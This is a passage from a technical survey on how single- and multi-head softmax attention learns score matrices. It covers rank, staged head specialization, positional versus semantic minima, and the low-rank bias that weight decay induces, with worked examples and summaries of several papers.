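The sums run over pairs of a key position k and a query position q, and a pair is selected if k is one of the K inputs that q needs. The score table PᵀWP therefore contains only two values, C₂ for selected pairs and −C₃ for all others.

This happens because the inputs at different positions are independent and have the same distribution. For a given query, the K inputs it needs are interchangeable, and so are the other D − K. As long as W_V is a multiple of V\*, the gradient for one query's column depends only on that query's selection. The learning problem is then the same for all D queries, except for which positions are selected.

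Each selected key receives the attention weight

p = 1/(K + (D − K)exp(−g)), where g = (C₂ + C₃)/√D

is the gap between selected and unselected scores. Only the sum C₂ + C₃ matters, because raising C₂ and lowering C₃ by the same amount is a softmax shift. If σ is the identity, the excess loss, meaning the loss beyond what the noise makes unavoidable, is

(D‖V\*‖²/2) · [K(1/K − C₁p)² + C₁²(1 − Kp)²/(D − K)],

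where ‖V\*‖² is the sum of the squared entries of V\*. The first term is the error in the weight of the selected inputs, and the second is the contribution of inputs that should have no weight. Both vanish only if C₁ = 1 and p = 1/K, and p approaches 1/K only as the gap goes to infinity.

The value weights overshoot during training. While attention is still spread out, p is too small, and a C₁ above one partly compensates. With 36 positions and K = 4, for example, the best C₁ is 2 when a third of the attention is on the selected inputs. The direction of W_V is right from the first step, but its size can be well off in the middle of training, which a cosine similarity would not show.

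The theorem requires D to be larger than some polynomial in M and K, and the learning rate η to be at most of order 1/(MD^(5/2)). After an initial phase of order KD²/(η‖V\*‖²) steps, the excess loss at step T lies between two constant multiples of

KD⁴/(ηT).

The rate is Θ(1/T). The gap g grows like half the logarithm of T, so the attention on unselected inputs shrinks like 1/√T, and squaring the error gives 1/T. The lower bound means that a sharper analysis of the same set-up could not give a faster rate. With the largest permitted learning rate, reaching an excess loss of ε takes on the order of MKD^(13/2)/ε steps, which is very large even for short sequences. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues trace the dependence on D partly to the loss, which sums errors over D columns, and partly to the division by √D, which means W must grow larger.

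The norm of W therefore grows throughout training while its direction stays fixed, so a large norm may only mean that training was long.

### Counting selections

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues do not state the rank of W, but it follows from their decomposition. As in the classifier, the gradients with respect to one query's scores sum to zero over the keys. Every column of the score table therefore keeps a sum of zero, which means that KC₂ = (D − K)C₃. Substituting this gives

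PᵀWP = K(C₂ + C₃)(S\* − J/D),

where J is the matrix whose entries are all one. Every column of S\* has mean 1/D, so the trained table is the target S\* with its column means subtracted, multiplied by a number that grows during training. Because P is orthogonal, W and the table have the same singular values. For the settings in the paper's synthetic experiments, the ranks are:

| Teacher | Positions D | Inputs per query K | Different selections | Rank of S\* | Rank of trained W |
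|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| one relevant group | 20 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| fixed set of tokens | 20 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| average pooling | 36 | 4 | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| cycle graph | 20 | 3 | 20 | 20 | 19 |

If all queries make the same selection, all columns of S\* are equal and its rank is 1. With pooling, S\* has nine square blocks along the diagonal, one for each pool, and so has nine linearly independent columns. These columns sum to a constant vector, which centring removes, so the trained matrix has rank 8.

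In the cycle graph, each of 20 nodes averages over itself and the node on either side. The matrix 3S\* then has the eigenvalues

1 + 2cos(2πk/20), for k = 0, 1, …, 19.

An eigenvalue would be zero only if the cosine were −1/2, which requires k = 20/3 or 40/3. Neither is a whole number, so the rank is 20. The eigenvalue 3, at k = 0, belongs to the constant vector and disappears with centring. The other 19 range in absolute value from 2.90 down to 0.18, and the largest nine are needed to reach 90% of their sum of squares. The matrix is therefore not approximately low-rank, even though each query uses only three inputs.

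The rank of W depends on how many different selections the queries make, and has little to do with how many inputs each selection contains. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues mention the case where K = 1 and every query selects its own position, which turns the teacher into an ordinary one-layer neural network. This is the sparsest possible selection, but W has rank D − 1, the highest that centring allows. When K = D, every query averages over all the inputs. Uniform attention is then correct from the start, so W stays at zero and the loss falls exponentially instead of like 1/T.

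The number of different selections is only an upper limit on the rank of S\*, because some selections may be linear combinations of others. On a cycle of 21 nodes, k = 7 and k = 14 give eigenvalues of zero. S\* then has rank 19 and W has rank 18, though all 21 nodes make different selections.

A high rank also makes it harder to interpret the matrix through its singular vectors. For the pooling teacher, all eight nonzero singular values are equal, so any orthonormal basis of an eight-dimensional space is a valid set of singular vectors. The first singular vector a computer returns will usually be an arbitrary mixture of pools. Comparing the columns of the score table directly works better, because two patches belong to the same pool exactly when their columns are equal.

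### The same patterns at low rank

These ranks result from training, and the attention patterns do not require them. *Learning Theory of Transformers* (2026) places the positions evenly around a circle and makes each score proportional to the cosine of the angle between the key and a point that depends on the query. Since cos(α − β) = cos α cos β + sin α sin β, the score table has rank 2 for any number of positions. Each query still attends most to a different key.

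A second cosine is enough for the cycle graph. Let θ be the angle between two of the 20 nodes, and let the score be

a(cos θ − 0.256 cos 2θ).

With the coefficient chosen exactly, a node and its two neighbours all have the score 0.744a, and the next nodes have 0.730a. As a grows, attention approaches one third on each of the three correct nodes. This table has rank 4, not 19. But a gap of 5 between the selected scores and the next highest requires a to be about 360, which makes the square root of the sum of squared entries about 150 times as large as in the trained table with the same gap.

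Gradient descent from zero on the merged matrix W follows the high-rank formula. A head with separate key and query weights of dimension 4 could not store that solution. Training would have to produce either something like the cosine table or a worse fit, and the theorem does not establish which. A low-rank matrix in such a head could therefore still encode many different selections, so we cannot infer the number of selections from the rank without knowing how the matrix was trained.

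### Synthetic experiments

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues ran six experiments with the settings in the table. They trained students on the pooling and cycle-graph teachers with both ReLU and leaky ReLU, and on the two teachers with a single selection. Each training step used 100 fresh Gaussian inputs. On logarithmic axes, the excess loss soon followed a line of slope −1, as the theorem predicts. The cosine similarity between the value matrix and V\* was high from the start.

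When the students were tested on inputs from an exponential distribution, their excess loss fell with a slope of about −1/2. This agrees with a second theorem, under which a student trained on Gaussian data has a loss at most ε above the teacher's for any inputs and responses with bounded second moments, where ε shrinks like 1/√T. Training on a heavy-tailed or skewed distribution instead of a Gaussian gave almost the same curves.

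The attention patterns matched S\* in all six experiments. Pooling gave diagonal blocks with weights near 1/4, the cycle graph gave a band with weights near 1/3, and the single selections gave a few bright rows. A plot of the pattern is more informative here than it was for the classifier, because the pattern no longer depends on the input. The logarithm of the pattern, with column means subtracted, is the centred score table divided by √D, so in principle the pattern determines W. But a plot is too coarse to recover W, because attention weights of 0.001 and 0.0001 look equally dark even though their scores, after division by √D, differ by 2.3. Checking the ranks would require the numbers behind the plots.

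The teacher supplies a separate target for every position, which probably helps. In the Gaussian experiment of Jelassi and colleagues, each image had only one label, and the position codes did not capture the structure.

### Blank patches in MNIST

The last experiment used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digit images. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues resized each image to 27 by 27 pixels, which gives 81 patches of 3 by 3 pixels. They trained a two-layer convolutional network with 16 filters and average pooling over nine patches. It reached a test accuracy of about 71%. They then used its first layer, including the pooling, as the teacher. The modest accuracy matters little because the student had to reproduce that layer's outputs, not classify digits.

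The student's loss quickly became small, and the cosine similarity between its value matrix and the teacher's filters rose above 0.9. The attention pattern matched the pooling pattern except in the first nine and last nine rows. These rows belong to keys at the border of the image, where the patches are almost entirely background, with pixel values of zero. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the lack of information in these patches.

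A patch that is always zero adds nothing to a weighted sum, but any attention it receives leaves less for the other patches. The loss therefore constrains the total attention on blank patches but not how that total is divided among them.

Suppose 18 patches are blank in every training image, and three of them belong to one pool of nine. The teacher gives each patch in this pool a weight of 1/9. To match the teacher, a student with the right value matrix has to give 1/9 to each of the pool's six patches with content, but it can put the remaining 1/3 on any blank patches, including those in other pools. If training starts from zero, the scores of all blank keys receive the same gradient for a given query and stay equal. The student then gives each of the 18 blank patches a weight of 1/54, while the teacher gives 1/9 to three of them and nothing to the others. Their outputs are still identical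 on all the training images.

In such a case, all blank patches have identical rows in the score table, so the rows don't show which pool a blank patch belongs to. The columns still do, because each blank patch has its own query, which puts a weight of 1/9 on each patch with content in its pool. Someone looking only at the rows might conclude that the teacher leaves the border patches out of its averages, and a low training loss would not reveal the mistake. The teacher's and student's outputs would differ on an image with ink at the border. The theorem about new data does not rule this out, because it assumes Gaussian training inputs, in which every patch varies.

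## Several groups and several heads: how the reading changes during training

In the one-head networks of Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, the score matrix points in its final direction from the start of training and then only grows, so an early reading gives the right answer. This no longer holds when a task uses several groups of inputs in different ways and the network has a head for each. In *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026) trained three-head transformers on such a task. The heads learned the groups one after another, the most important first, so a reading taken partway through training can describe the network correctly and still miss part of the task.

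### A Markov chain with three groups

The network has to predict the next token of a random sequence. Each token is one of 50 states, represented by a one-hot vector, and its distribution depends on the last w tokens, which makes the sequence a Markov chain of order w:

x_{t+1} ~ softmax( Σₖ Aₖ\* Σ_{i∈I(k)} αᵢ x_{t−i} ).

The sets I(1), …, I(h) divide the last w positions into h groups. The weights αᵢ sum to one within each group, so the chain takes a weighted average of each group's tokens and multiplies it by that group's matrix Aₖ\*. It adds these products to get the logits, which softmax turns into probabilities.

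In the main experiment w is 12 and h is 3, with equal weights within each group. The first group contains the current token and the three before it, the second group the four before those, and the third group the oldest four. The matrices are random orthogonal matrices multiplied by 28.9, 17 and 10, so each group is m = 1.7 times as strong as the next. When a group's four tokens are all different, the first group typically shifts a logit by about 2.0, the second by 1.2 and the third by 0.7. Even a shift of 0.7 about doubles or halves the odds of a state.

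### One head per group

A head applies the same value matrix to everything it selects. Three groups with unrelated matrices therefore need at least three heads. Yüksel and colleagues write down a solution in which head k has the value matrix Aₖ\* and spreads its attention evenly over group k. If one-hot position codes are stacked below the content, the score matrix of head k needs only its position block:

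W₂₂ = λ Σ_{i∈I(k)} Σₚ e_{p−i} eₚᵀ.

Here eₚ is the code of position p, and p runs over the positions from which the network makes a prediction. An entry is λ if the key is i places before the query for some i in the group, and zero otherwise, so the block has diagonal stripes. With λ = 5 and 20 visible keys, a group of four receives about 97% of the attention.

This block, like the trained matrix for the cycle graph, is far from low-rank. With 20 query positions its rank is 20, because each column has its last nonzero entry in a different row. A reader can centre the columns and average the scores along each diagonal instead of computing singular vectors. The averages give one number for each distance between key and query.

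That average must exclude entries where the key comes after the query. A mask removes the scores for those keys so that the network cannot look ahead. If training acts directly on the merged matrix and the position codes are one-hot, those entries never receive a gradient. They keep their random initial values, shrunk slightly by weight decay, so any structure in them is accidental.

### The reading at four moments

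Yüksel and colleagues plotted the attention patterns of a standard one-block transformer during training. The last column of the table shows what someone might conclude about the task from each plot.

| Training step | Where the three heads attend | Likely conclusion about the task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | evenly over all positions | no position matters more than another |
| 60 | all mainly on group 1, one slightly on group 2 | only the last four tokens matter, and one head would be enough |
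| 300 | two on group 1, one on group 2 | only the last eight tokens matter, and one head is redundant |
| 1000 | one on each group | twelve tokens matter, in three groups |

Only the last row describes the chain correctly, but the conclusions at steps 60 and 300 are good descriptions of the network at those steps. To test this, Yüksel and colleagues trained other transformers restricted to the last 4, 8 or 12 tokens. They then compared the unrestricted network's predictions with those of each restricted model, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are equal. The unrestricted network's predictions came close first to those of the 4-token model, then the 8-token model and finally the 12-token model. Early in training, the network had not yet learned to use the older tokens, so reading its weights could not reveal them.

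Even at step 1000, the plot understates the current token's effect. The standard transformer has a skip connection that passes each position's input around the attention layer, and the network learns the current token's effect mostly through this connection. The current token therefore receives less attention than the other tokens in its group.

The step numbers are specific to this experiment. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that transformers learn task-relevant attention patterns abruptly and at random times, though larger models learn them earlier on average. So a flat loss curve is weak evidence that the last group has appeared in the attention weights.

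### Why the heads compete

To explain the stages, Yüksel and colleagues analysed a simpler regression task. Each group is a single position, and the target is the sum of the matrices Aₖ\* applied to the inputs at those positions, plus noise. The network predicts only at the last position, so each head has one score per key. The softmax of these scores gives the attention vector sₖ, which does not depend on content. The inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance, and the matrices Aₖ\* are orthogonal to one another when flattened into vectors. The size of each matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and the sizes satisfy m₁ > m₂ > … > m_h.

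Under these assumptions, training becomes a tensor factorization. A tensor here is a stack of matrices with one slot per position. The target stack G has Aₖ\* in the slot of the k-th relevant position and zeros in the irrelevant slots. The network's stack is

P = V₁ ⊗ s₁ + … + V_h ⊗ s_h,

where Vₖ ⊗ sₖ has the value matrix Vₖ in every slot, multiplied by the attention that head k pays to that slot. The excess loss is half the sum of squared differences between G and P.

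Suppose all heads start with zero value matrices and uniform attention. The value matrices move first, towards the average of all the slots in G. Attention then begins to change, and the initial rate for each position is proportional to its squared size minus the mean squared size over all positions. Yüksel and colleagues simulated a case with 40 positions and sizes 2.89, 1.7 and 1. The initial rates are proportional to 8.05, 2.58 and 0.69 for the relevant positions, and to −0.31 for each of the others. In every head, attention to position 1 therefore initially grows about three times as fast as attention to position 2. As a head attends more to position 1, its value matrix becomes more like A₁\*, which further strengthens its attention to position 1.

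Yüksel and colleagues call this the competitive phase. They prove that if the heads are exactly equal, and the initial value matrix and attention favour the first feature at least as much as any other, then every head ends with all its attention on position 1 and the value matrix A₁\*/h. Starting with zero values and uniform attention satisfies the condition on the initial value matrix and attention.

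Heads that start equal receive equal gradients, so they stay equal throughout training. Their combined output is h(V ⊗ s), a single term of the factorization, however many heads there are. In the simulated case, 32% of the initial squared error would remain however long training continued. Sampling noise would not separate the heads, because they are all trained on the same batch. The single-head proofs in the previous sections could start from zero weights, but a network with several heads must start with some difference between them.

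If the heads differ by a small amount ε at the start, a second theorem guarantees that they stay within ε·exp(ct) of the equal-heads solution until time log(1/ε)/(2c), for some constant c. Making the difference ten times smaller lengthens this guaranteed period only by a fixed amount.

The sizes of the value matrices are misleading at this stage. With three heads, each head's value matrix holds a third of A₁\* and has a size of 0.96. That is smaller than the value matrix of the head for the least important feature at the end of training, which has a size of 1.

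### How one head breaks away

Once all heads attend to position 1, further progress is slow. Suppose one head still puts a small attention weight ε on position 2. A₂\* enters its value matrix at a rate of order ε, but its scores change at a rate of order ε² and its attention weights at a rate of order ε³, because softmax responds very little when one weight is close to one. The value matrix can therefore reveal the next group well before the scores do during this plateau.

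As the head's value matrix turns towards A₂\*, the head also applies that matrix to the input at position 1, where most of its attention still is. The other heads' value matrices gain a negative multiple of A₂\*, which corrects this error. Yüksel and colleagues call this the cooperative phase. The negative multiples fade as the departing head's attention moves away from position 1.

The same negative parts appeared in a reduced transformer trained on the Markov chain. While head 2 was learning the second group, the value matrices of heads 1 and 3 were negatively aligned with A₂\*. Later, while head 3 was learning the third group, head 1's value matrix was negatively aligned with A₃\*. Someone reading head 1 alone at either time would attribute to the recent tokens an effect that the chain does not contain.

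The proof for this phase covers an idealized version of the equations. All heads but one attend only to position 1 and adjust their value matrices instantly. The remaining head starts near position 1 with a slight lean towards the second feature, stronger in its value matrix than in its attention, and it puts a little attention on at least one position beyond the first two. The theorem also assumes that this head never returns to position 1. Under these assumptions, the head ends with all its attention on position 2 and the value matrix A₂\*. A similar theorem covers each later head.

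Yüksel and colleagues linked the stages with a simulation. They restarted the idealized equations at the beginning of the second and third stages, and the resulting curves closely followed those of the full regression model. No theorem covers training from a random start through all the stages.

### What changes the stages

For most of their ablations, Yüksel and colleagues used a reduced transformer without normalization, skip connections or the feed-forward layer, and with keys and queries merged into one matrix per head. This reduced model still learned in stages. They initialized the value matrices to zero and drew the initial entries of the score matrices uniformly from [−u, u]. Smaller values of u slowed learning. With u = 0, the network learned one pattern and then stopped improving, as the theorem for equal heads predicts.

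The ratio m between the strengths of successive groups determines how clearly the stages separate. At m = 1.5, training had three stages, but the bumps in the loss were less pronounced than at m = 1.7. At m = 1.3, the three stages overlapped. At m = 1, where all groups are equally strong, the network learned one group first and then the other two together. The order in which heads specialize is therefore evidence about the groups' importance only if the groups differ enough in strength.

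Recency does not explain the order. When Yüksel and colleagues made the most distant group the most important, the stages were, if anything, easier to see. When they gave the two positions in a group unequal weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the heads attended more to the heavier position. Reproducing those weights exactly requires a score difference of log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, so the scores can also reflect importance within a group.

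The stages also appeared when every training step used fresh data, so they are not a side effect of overfitting. But when the training set was fixed (9,000 sequences by default), the later stages disappeared below certain sizes. With a small enough set, the network learned to copy only from the most important positions. Early stopping, which keeps the weights with the best validation loss, can thus select a network that uses only the stronger groups. Yüksel and colleagues suggest this could be useful, since a model with a shorter memory may predict better when data are scarce. It also means that a group's absence from the weights may reflect the amount of data rather than the task.

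### Different groups for the same task

Even a fully trained network need not have one head per group. Yüksel and colleagues give an example with two groups of one token each, where the logits are A₁\*x_{t−1} + A₂\*x_{t−2}. The obvious solution has one head on each token. But two heads with the attention weights (2/3, 1/3) and (1/3, 2/3) produce exactly the same logits if their value matrices are

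B₁ = 2A₁\* − A₂\* and B₂ = −A₁\* + 2A₂\*.

The token x_{t−1}, for instance, is multiplied by (2/3)B₁ + (1/3)B₂ = A₁\*. With suitable value matrices, any two different ways of dividing attention between the tokens would work. Someone who looked only at the scores of the mixed solution would conclude that the task uses both tokens as a single group.

This ambiguity is separate from factor freedom, because here the score matrices differ. Removing it requires combining the heads. For each distance i, the network applies a single matrix to the token i places back, which is the sum over heads of the attention at that distance times the head's value matrix. The chain determines these combined matrices, apart from constants that don't affect the probabilities, and they are the same for both solutions. Positions belong to the same group if their combined matrices are proportional. Calculating these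 matrices requires the value weights, so the score matrices alone are not enough to identify the groups.

In the default setting, training consistently found the disjoint solution. Yüksel and colleagues saw almost no difference in the learning dynamics when they trained without weight decay, although weight decay could favour the disjoint solution because the mixed one needs larger value matrices (five times the squared size, if A₁\* and A₂\* are orthogonal and equally large).

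The course of training offers a better explanation. All heads first attend to the first group, then leave it one at a time. A departing head could stop halfway, with its attention split evenly between positions 1 and 2 and the value matrix 2A₂\*, while the other heads cancel the unwanted part. The predictions would be the same as if it had moved completely to position 2. In the idealized equations, the head continues to position 2 because it still puts a little attention on irrelevant positions. Without that leftover attention, the proof gives no reason for the head to move further. The heads are therefore disjoint because of how the network trained, and a network with the same predictions but a different training history could have mixed heads.

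When groups overlap, it can easily become unclear which head corresponds to which group. Yüksel and colleagues tried the groups {5, 6, 7, 8}, {3, 4, 5, 6} and {1, 2, 3, 4}, where each number is a distance into the past and the first group has the strongest matrix. The networks still learned in stages, but those with three heads learned the positions in a different order from those with four. If the weights within each group are equal, the chain applies A₁\*/4 to the tokens 7 and 8 steps back, (A₁\* + A₂\*)/4 to those 5 and 6 back, (A₂\* + A₃\*)/4 to those 3 and 4 back, and A₃\*/4 to those 1 and 2 back. Four heads can therefore reproduce the task exactly if each attends to one of these pairs, even though none of the pairs is one of the three groups that generated the data.

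Other architectures lead to mixed heads more readily. Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, studied a task where the network must retrieve one token that carries a signal made up of several hidden directions. The network averages its heads' outputs, and the heads have no value matrices of their own. The heads first move together towards the mean signal, if there is one, and then specialize in stages, from the strongest remaining direction to the weakest. Directions of equal strength are learned together. This process resembles the two phases on the Markov chain, but with ordinary softmax each head ends up with a combination of directions, such as the first minus the second. Heads tended to align with single directions only when Sagitova and colleagues replaced softmax with a version that normalizes all heads jointly.

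Heads can also have different weights without having learned different things. Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Attention Head Specialization*, analysed a two-head version of the retrieval task on a fixed training set, where more data lets the heads recover weaker directions. With weak regularization and too little data, the two heads acquired different weights entirely because of noise in the training sample, although both were equally aligned with every hidden direction. Retraining on a new sample would be a useful check, since only differences that reflect the task should reappear.

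## How the amount of data and weight decay shape the learned matrix

The proof for the one-group classifier assumed unlimited data, no weight decay, and gradient descent on a merged score matrix that started at zero. In ordinary training, the sample is finite and noisy, weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step, and the head has separate key and query weights that start at random values. These differences can change both the rank of the score matrix and its direction, so a nearly rank-one matrix is weaker evidence about the task than one might conclude from the proof.

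### One task, two readings

Cui, Behrens and colleagues (2024), in *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model*, analysed a task that a head can partly solve either by position or by content. Each sentence consists of two tokens, x₁ and x₂, which are independent Gaussian vectors with d entries. A teacher replaces each token with a weighted average of both, using the table of weights

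(1 − ω) · softmax(content scores) + ω · A.

The content score of token i for token j is (q\*·xᵢ)(q\*·xⱼ)/d, where q\* is a fixed random vector. The table A is the same for every sentence, and in the main experiments it gives a weight of 0.6 to a token's own position and 0.4 to the other. The mixing parameter ω runs from 0, where the teacher selects by content alone, to 1, where only position matters.

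The student is a head whose keys and queries share a single weight vector q. It adds opposite position codes, p₁ = p and p₂ = −p, to the two tokens, and the score of token i for token j is

(q·(xᵢ + pᵢ))(q·(xⱼ + pⱼ))/d.

The score matrix is qqᵀ times a factor of 1/d, so it has rank one whatever the student learns. It also has no separate blocks, because the codes are added to the content, so only the direction of q can show how the student selects inputs.

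Cui and colleagues found two important local minima of the training loss. In the positional minimum, q overlaps with p but not, for large d, with q\*. The position part of the score is m² for a token's own position and −m² for the other, where m = q·p/√d. If we ignore content, each token's attention weight on itself is 1/(1 + exp(−2m²)), which is always more than half. This roughly matches the teacher's average behaviour. In the content minimum, which they call semantic, q overlaps with q\* but not with p. The teacher uses both mechanisms whenever ω lies strictly between 0 and 1, but the student's weights at either minimum show only one of them.

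Which minimum has the lower training loss depends on n/d, the number of training sentences divided by the number of entries per token. The positional minimum is lower until n/d passes a threshold, after which the content minimum is lower. The threshold rises with ω, because a weaker content signal takes more data to find. Cui and colleagues computed the threshold, which has no simple formula, by numerically solving a system of equations for the overlaps. At ω = 0.3 it is below n/d = 2, or fewer than 2,000 sentences in their experiments with d = 1,000. Their derivation meets the standards of theoretical physics but is not a full proof. Its predictions agree well with gradient descent runs that started near one minimum or the other.

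It makes sense that position comes first, because the teacher's average table has only four entries, which a modest sample determines well, while q\* has d unknown entries. But the positional student uses position poorly. In the main example, it made larger test errors than a two-by-two table of fixed weights fitted to the same data. The student beat that table only above a second threshold, which was at least as high as the first in every setting that Cui and colleagues tried.

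More data does not guarantee that the network learns to select by content, because training may not reach the lower minimum. Cui and colleagues ran the optimizer Adam 140 times from random starting points with d = 100 and n/d = 2. Some runs ended in the positional minimum, some in the content minimum and some in neither. For larger d, fewer runs reached the content minimum than the positional one, and many reached neither. Someone with only one trained network therefore cannot tell whether it selects by position because of the task, a shortage of data or an unlucky starting point. Using separate key and query weights raised the threshold sample size, while training the value matrix as well made little difference.

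### Why decay on two factors lowers the rank

The student's rank was fixed in advance. In an ordinary head, the rank can vary up to the head dimension, and weight decay affects it. Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024) worked out this effect for attention in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*.

Suppose training adds the L2 penalty

(λ/2)(‖W_K‖² + ‖W_Q‖²)

to the loss, where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. At first sight this penalizes only the size of the weights. But many pairs of factors give the same score matrix W = W_KᵀW_Q, so the relevant question is how cheaply a head can store a given W. Let σᵢ be the singular values of W and uᵢ and vᵢ its singular vectors. Then

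σᵢ = uᵢᵀWvᵢ = (W_Kuᵢ)·(W_Qvᵢ) ≤ ½(|W_Kuᵢ|² + |W_Qvᵢ|²).

The last step holds because a dot product is at most the product of the two lengths, which is at most the average of their squares. Now add these inequalities for all i. The vectors uᵢ are orthogonal and have length one, so the sum of |W_Kuᵢ|² is at most ‖W_K‖², and the same argument works for the queries. This gives

σ₁ + σ₂ + … ≤ ½(‖W_K‖² + ‖W_Q‖²).

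A head can reach equality by storing √σᵢ uᵢᵀ as the rows of W_K and √σᵢ vᵢᵀ as the rows of W_Q. The lowest possible penalty for W is therefore λ times its nuclear norm, which is the sum of its singular values.

Kobayashi and colleagues prove that the two penalties have matching local minima, given the limit that the head dimension puts on the rank. The equivalence also appears well before training converges. Consider the difference

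M = W_KW_Kᵀ − W_QW_Qᵀ.

If training takes very small steps, the data loss changes both products at the same rate, and these changes cancel in M. That leaves only the penalty, which gives dM/dt = −2λM, so M shrinks like exp(−2λt). When M is zero, the inequality above becomes an equality.

A small example shows why the nuclear norm lowers the rank. Let the loss be half the sum of squared differences between W and a target with singular values 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and add a penalty of λ times the nuclear norm of W. The best W keeps the target's singular vectors, subtracts λ from each singular value and replaces negative results with zero. With λ = 0.4, the values become 0.6, 0.4, 0.2, 0 and 0, and the rank drops from 5 to 3. Training the merged matrix with the penalty (λ/2)‖W‖² instead would divide each value by 1.4, giving 0.71, 0.57, 0.43, 0.29 and 0.14, and the rank would stay at 5.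 Kobayashi and colleagues simulated the factored version with this target and found that the singular values fell linearly as λ increased, until they reached zero.

Most transformers are trained with AdamW, an optimizer that shrinks the weights directly instead of adding a penalty to the loss. Kobayashi and colleagues show that, under simplifying assumptions, the points where AdamW settles are the same as those for training with an L2 penalty of a different strength.

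### Very weak decay and the widest margin

Even a tiny λ can determine the direction of W. Suppose every query has one correct key, and the loss keeps falling as that key's attention approaches one. Without a penalty, the score gaps would grow forever. As the penalty λ shrinks towards zero, W also grows without limit, but its direction approaches that of the smallest-norm matrix for which every correct key outscores every other key by at least 1. A support vector machine solves the same problem when it separates two classes with the widest possible margin. Ataee Tarzanagh and colleagues developed this view of attention in two 2023 papers, *Max-Margin Token Selection in Attention Mechanism* and *Transformers as Support Vector Machines*.

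The relevant norm depends on how the head stores W. For a merged matrix with an L2 penalty, it is the square root of the sum of squared entries. For separate key and query matrices, it is the nuclear norm, as derived above.

But a small nuclear norm need not mean a low rank. For example, suppose there are 20 positions with one-hot codes, and each query selects its own position. The table with 0.95 on the diagonal and −0.05 elsewhere has gaps of exactly 1, rank 19 and nuclear norm 19. No other table with these gaps has a smaller nuclear norm, because averaging any optimal table over all relabellings of the positions gives another optimal table, with one value on the diagonal and another everywhere else. The smallest nuclear norm among such tables is 19.

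The rank-2 cosine table from the discussion of pooling and graphs also makes each query select its own position. It needs a nuclear norm of about 409 to reach gaps of 1, so weight decay favours the high-rank solution by a wide margin if the head dimension is at least 19. Decay removes directions that contribute little to the fit, but it does not push the matrix toward a low-rank encoding of many different selections.

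### Noise spreads the spectrum and decay trims it

Training on a finite sample adds spurious directions to W. Boncoraglio, Erba and colleagues (2025), in *Single-Head Attention in High Dimensions*, calculated how these directions interact with weight decay. Their inputs are short sequences of d-dimensional Gaussian tokens without position codes. The student is a single head that learns to reproduce the attention produced by a target score matrix W₀ of rank p₀, with random noise added to the scores. Its keys and queries share the same weights, so its score matrix W is symmetric with no negative eigenvalues, and its singular values are its eigenvalues.

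The number of samples n is proportional to d², and α = n/d² measures the amount of data. (Cui and colleagues could work with n proportional to d because their student had only one weight vector to learn.) For large d, the matrix with the lowest training loss behaves like

W = η · ReLU(W₀ + δZ − εI).

Here Z is a symmetric matrix of random Gaussian noise, scaled so that its eigenvalues fill the interval from −2 to 2, and ReLU acts on the eigenvalues. In the formula, noise of strength δ first spreads out the target's eigenvalues. Weight decay then subtracts the threshold ε from each eigenvalue and sets any negative result to zero. Finally, the factor η rescales the remaining eigenvalues. Both δ and ε shrink as α grows.

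Suppose the target has a single nonzero eigenvalue, equal to 3, and δ = 1. By a standard result on random matrices, the noise moves this eigenvalue to 3 + 1/3 and spreads the others between −2 and 2. With ε = 2, only the large eigenvalue remains, and W has rank one. With ε = 0.5, about a third of the noise eigenvalues also remain, so for d = 200 the rank is about 69. The top eigenvector is the same in both cases, and its alignment with the target direction is about 0.94. The exact rank is therefore a poor guide to the target here, but the single eigenvalue well above the rest is a good one. If the target's eigenvalue were below δ, no eigenvalue would stand out from the noise, and the target direction would be lost.

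Boncoraglio and colleagues compared the formula with weights trained by Adam, using d = 200, 64 runs and four amounts of data. The target had rank d/2, and its nonzero eigenvalues varied in size.

| α | Samples at d = 200 |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2,000 |
| 0.5 | 20,000 |
| 4 | 160,000 |
| 40 | 1,600,000 |

The predicted spectra agreed with the trained ones, including the spike of eigenvalues at exactly zero. With the least data, the rank collapsed. As α increased, eigenvalues spread out from the main group and larger ones separated from it. For large α, the spectrum had split into two groups and followed the target increasingly closely.

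The small eigenvalues can keep the matrix's rank above the target's even when data are plentiful. For a fixed λ and noisy data, ε falls roughly like 1/n but δ only like 1/√n, so the threshold eventually becomes small compared with the noise. About half of the directions that the target ignores then keep a small positive eigenvalue. At d = 200, a target of rank 100 would produce a matrix of rank about 150. Estimating the target's rank therefore requires counting only the eigenvalues above the gap.

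Scarce data can also produce a low rank when decay is extremely weak. If many matrices fit the training set perfectly, any positive λ favours the one with the smallest nuclear norm. Boncoraglio and colleagues give an equation for the amount of data at which that matrix equals the target in the noiseless case. For sequences of two tokens, the solution is about 0.21d² samples for a target of rank d/2 and about 0.05d² for one of rank d/20. A symmetric matrix has about d²/2 free entries and each sample supplies two independent attention weights, so counting unknowns would give 0.25d² for any rank. With less data than recovery requires, the chosen matrix may have low rank only because a small nuclear norm was enough to fit the data.

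Boncoraglio and colleagues also trained the merged matrix directly, with an ordinary L2 penalty. They tuned the penalties for both models. For a noisy target of rank d/20, the factored head had a clearly lower test error at every α, even though the merged matrix can represent more functions. For targets of very low rank, the factored head needs on the order of dp₀ samples, while the merged matrix needs on the order of d². The pressure towards low rank therefore helps when the target has low rank.

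Boncoraglio and colleagues present these results as claims supported by a proof sketch, not as theorems. The formula describes the best possible fit to the training set, and simulations provide the evidence that Adam reaches that fit. Real text is also far from Gaussian data with equal variance in all directions. For power-law targets, whose eigenvalues fall off gradually, the stronger directions emerge with less training data than the weaker ones, much as the less important groups in the Markov chain disappeared when the training set was small.

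### How strong the effect is in language models

Kobayashi and colleagues trained language models with 125 million parameters and varied only the decay on the attention weights. They measured the fraction of singular values needed to reach 95% of the total. This fraction fell for both the score matrix and the product of the value and output weights as decay increased. A decay of 0.1, a common choice for large models, lowered the fraction noticeably compared with no decay.

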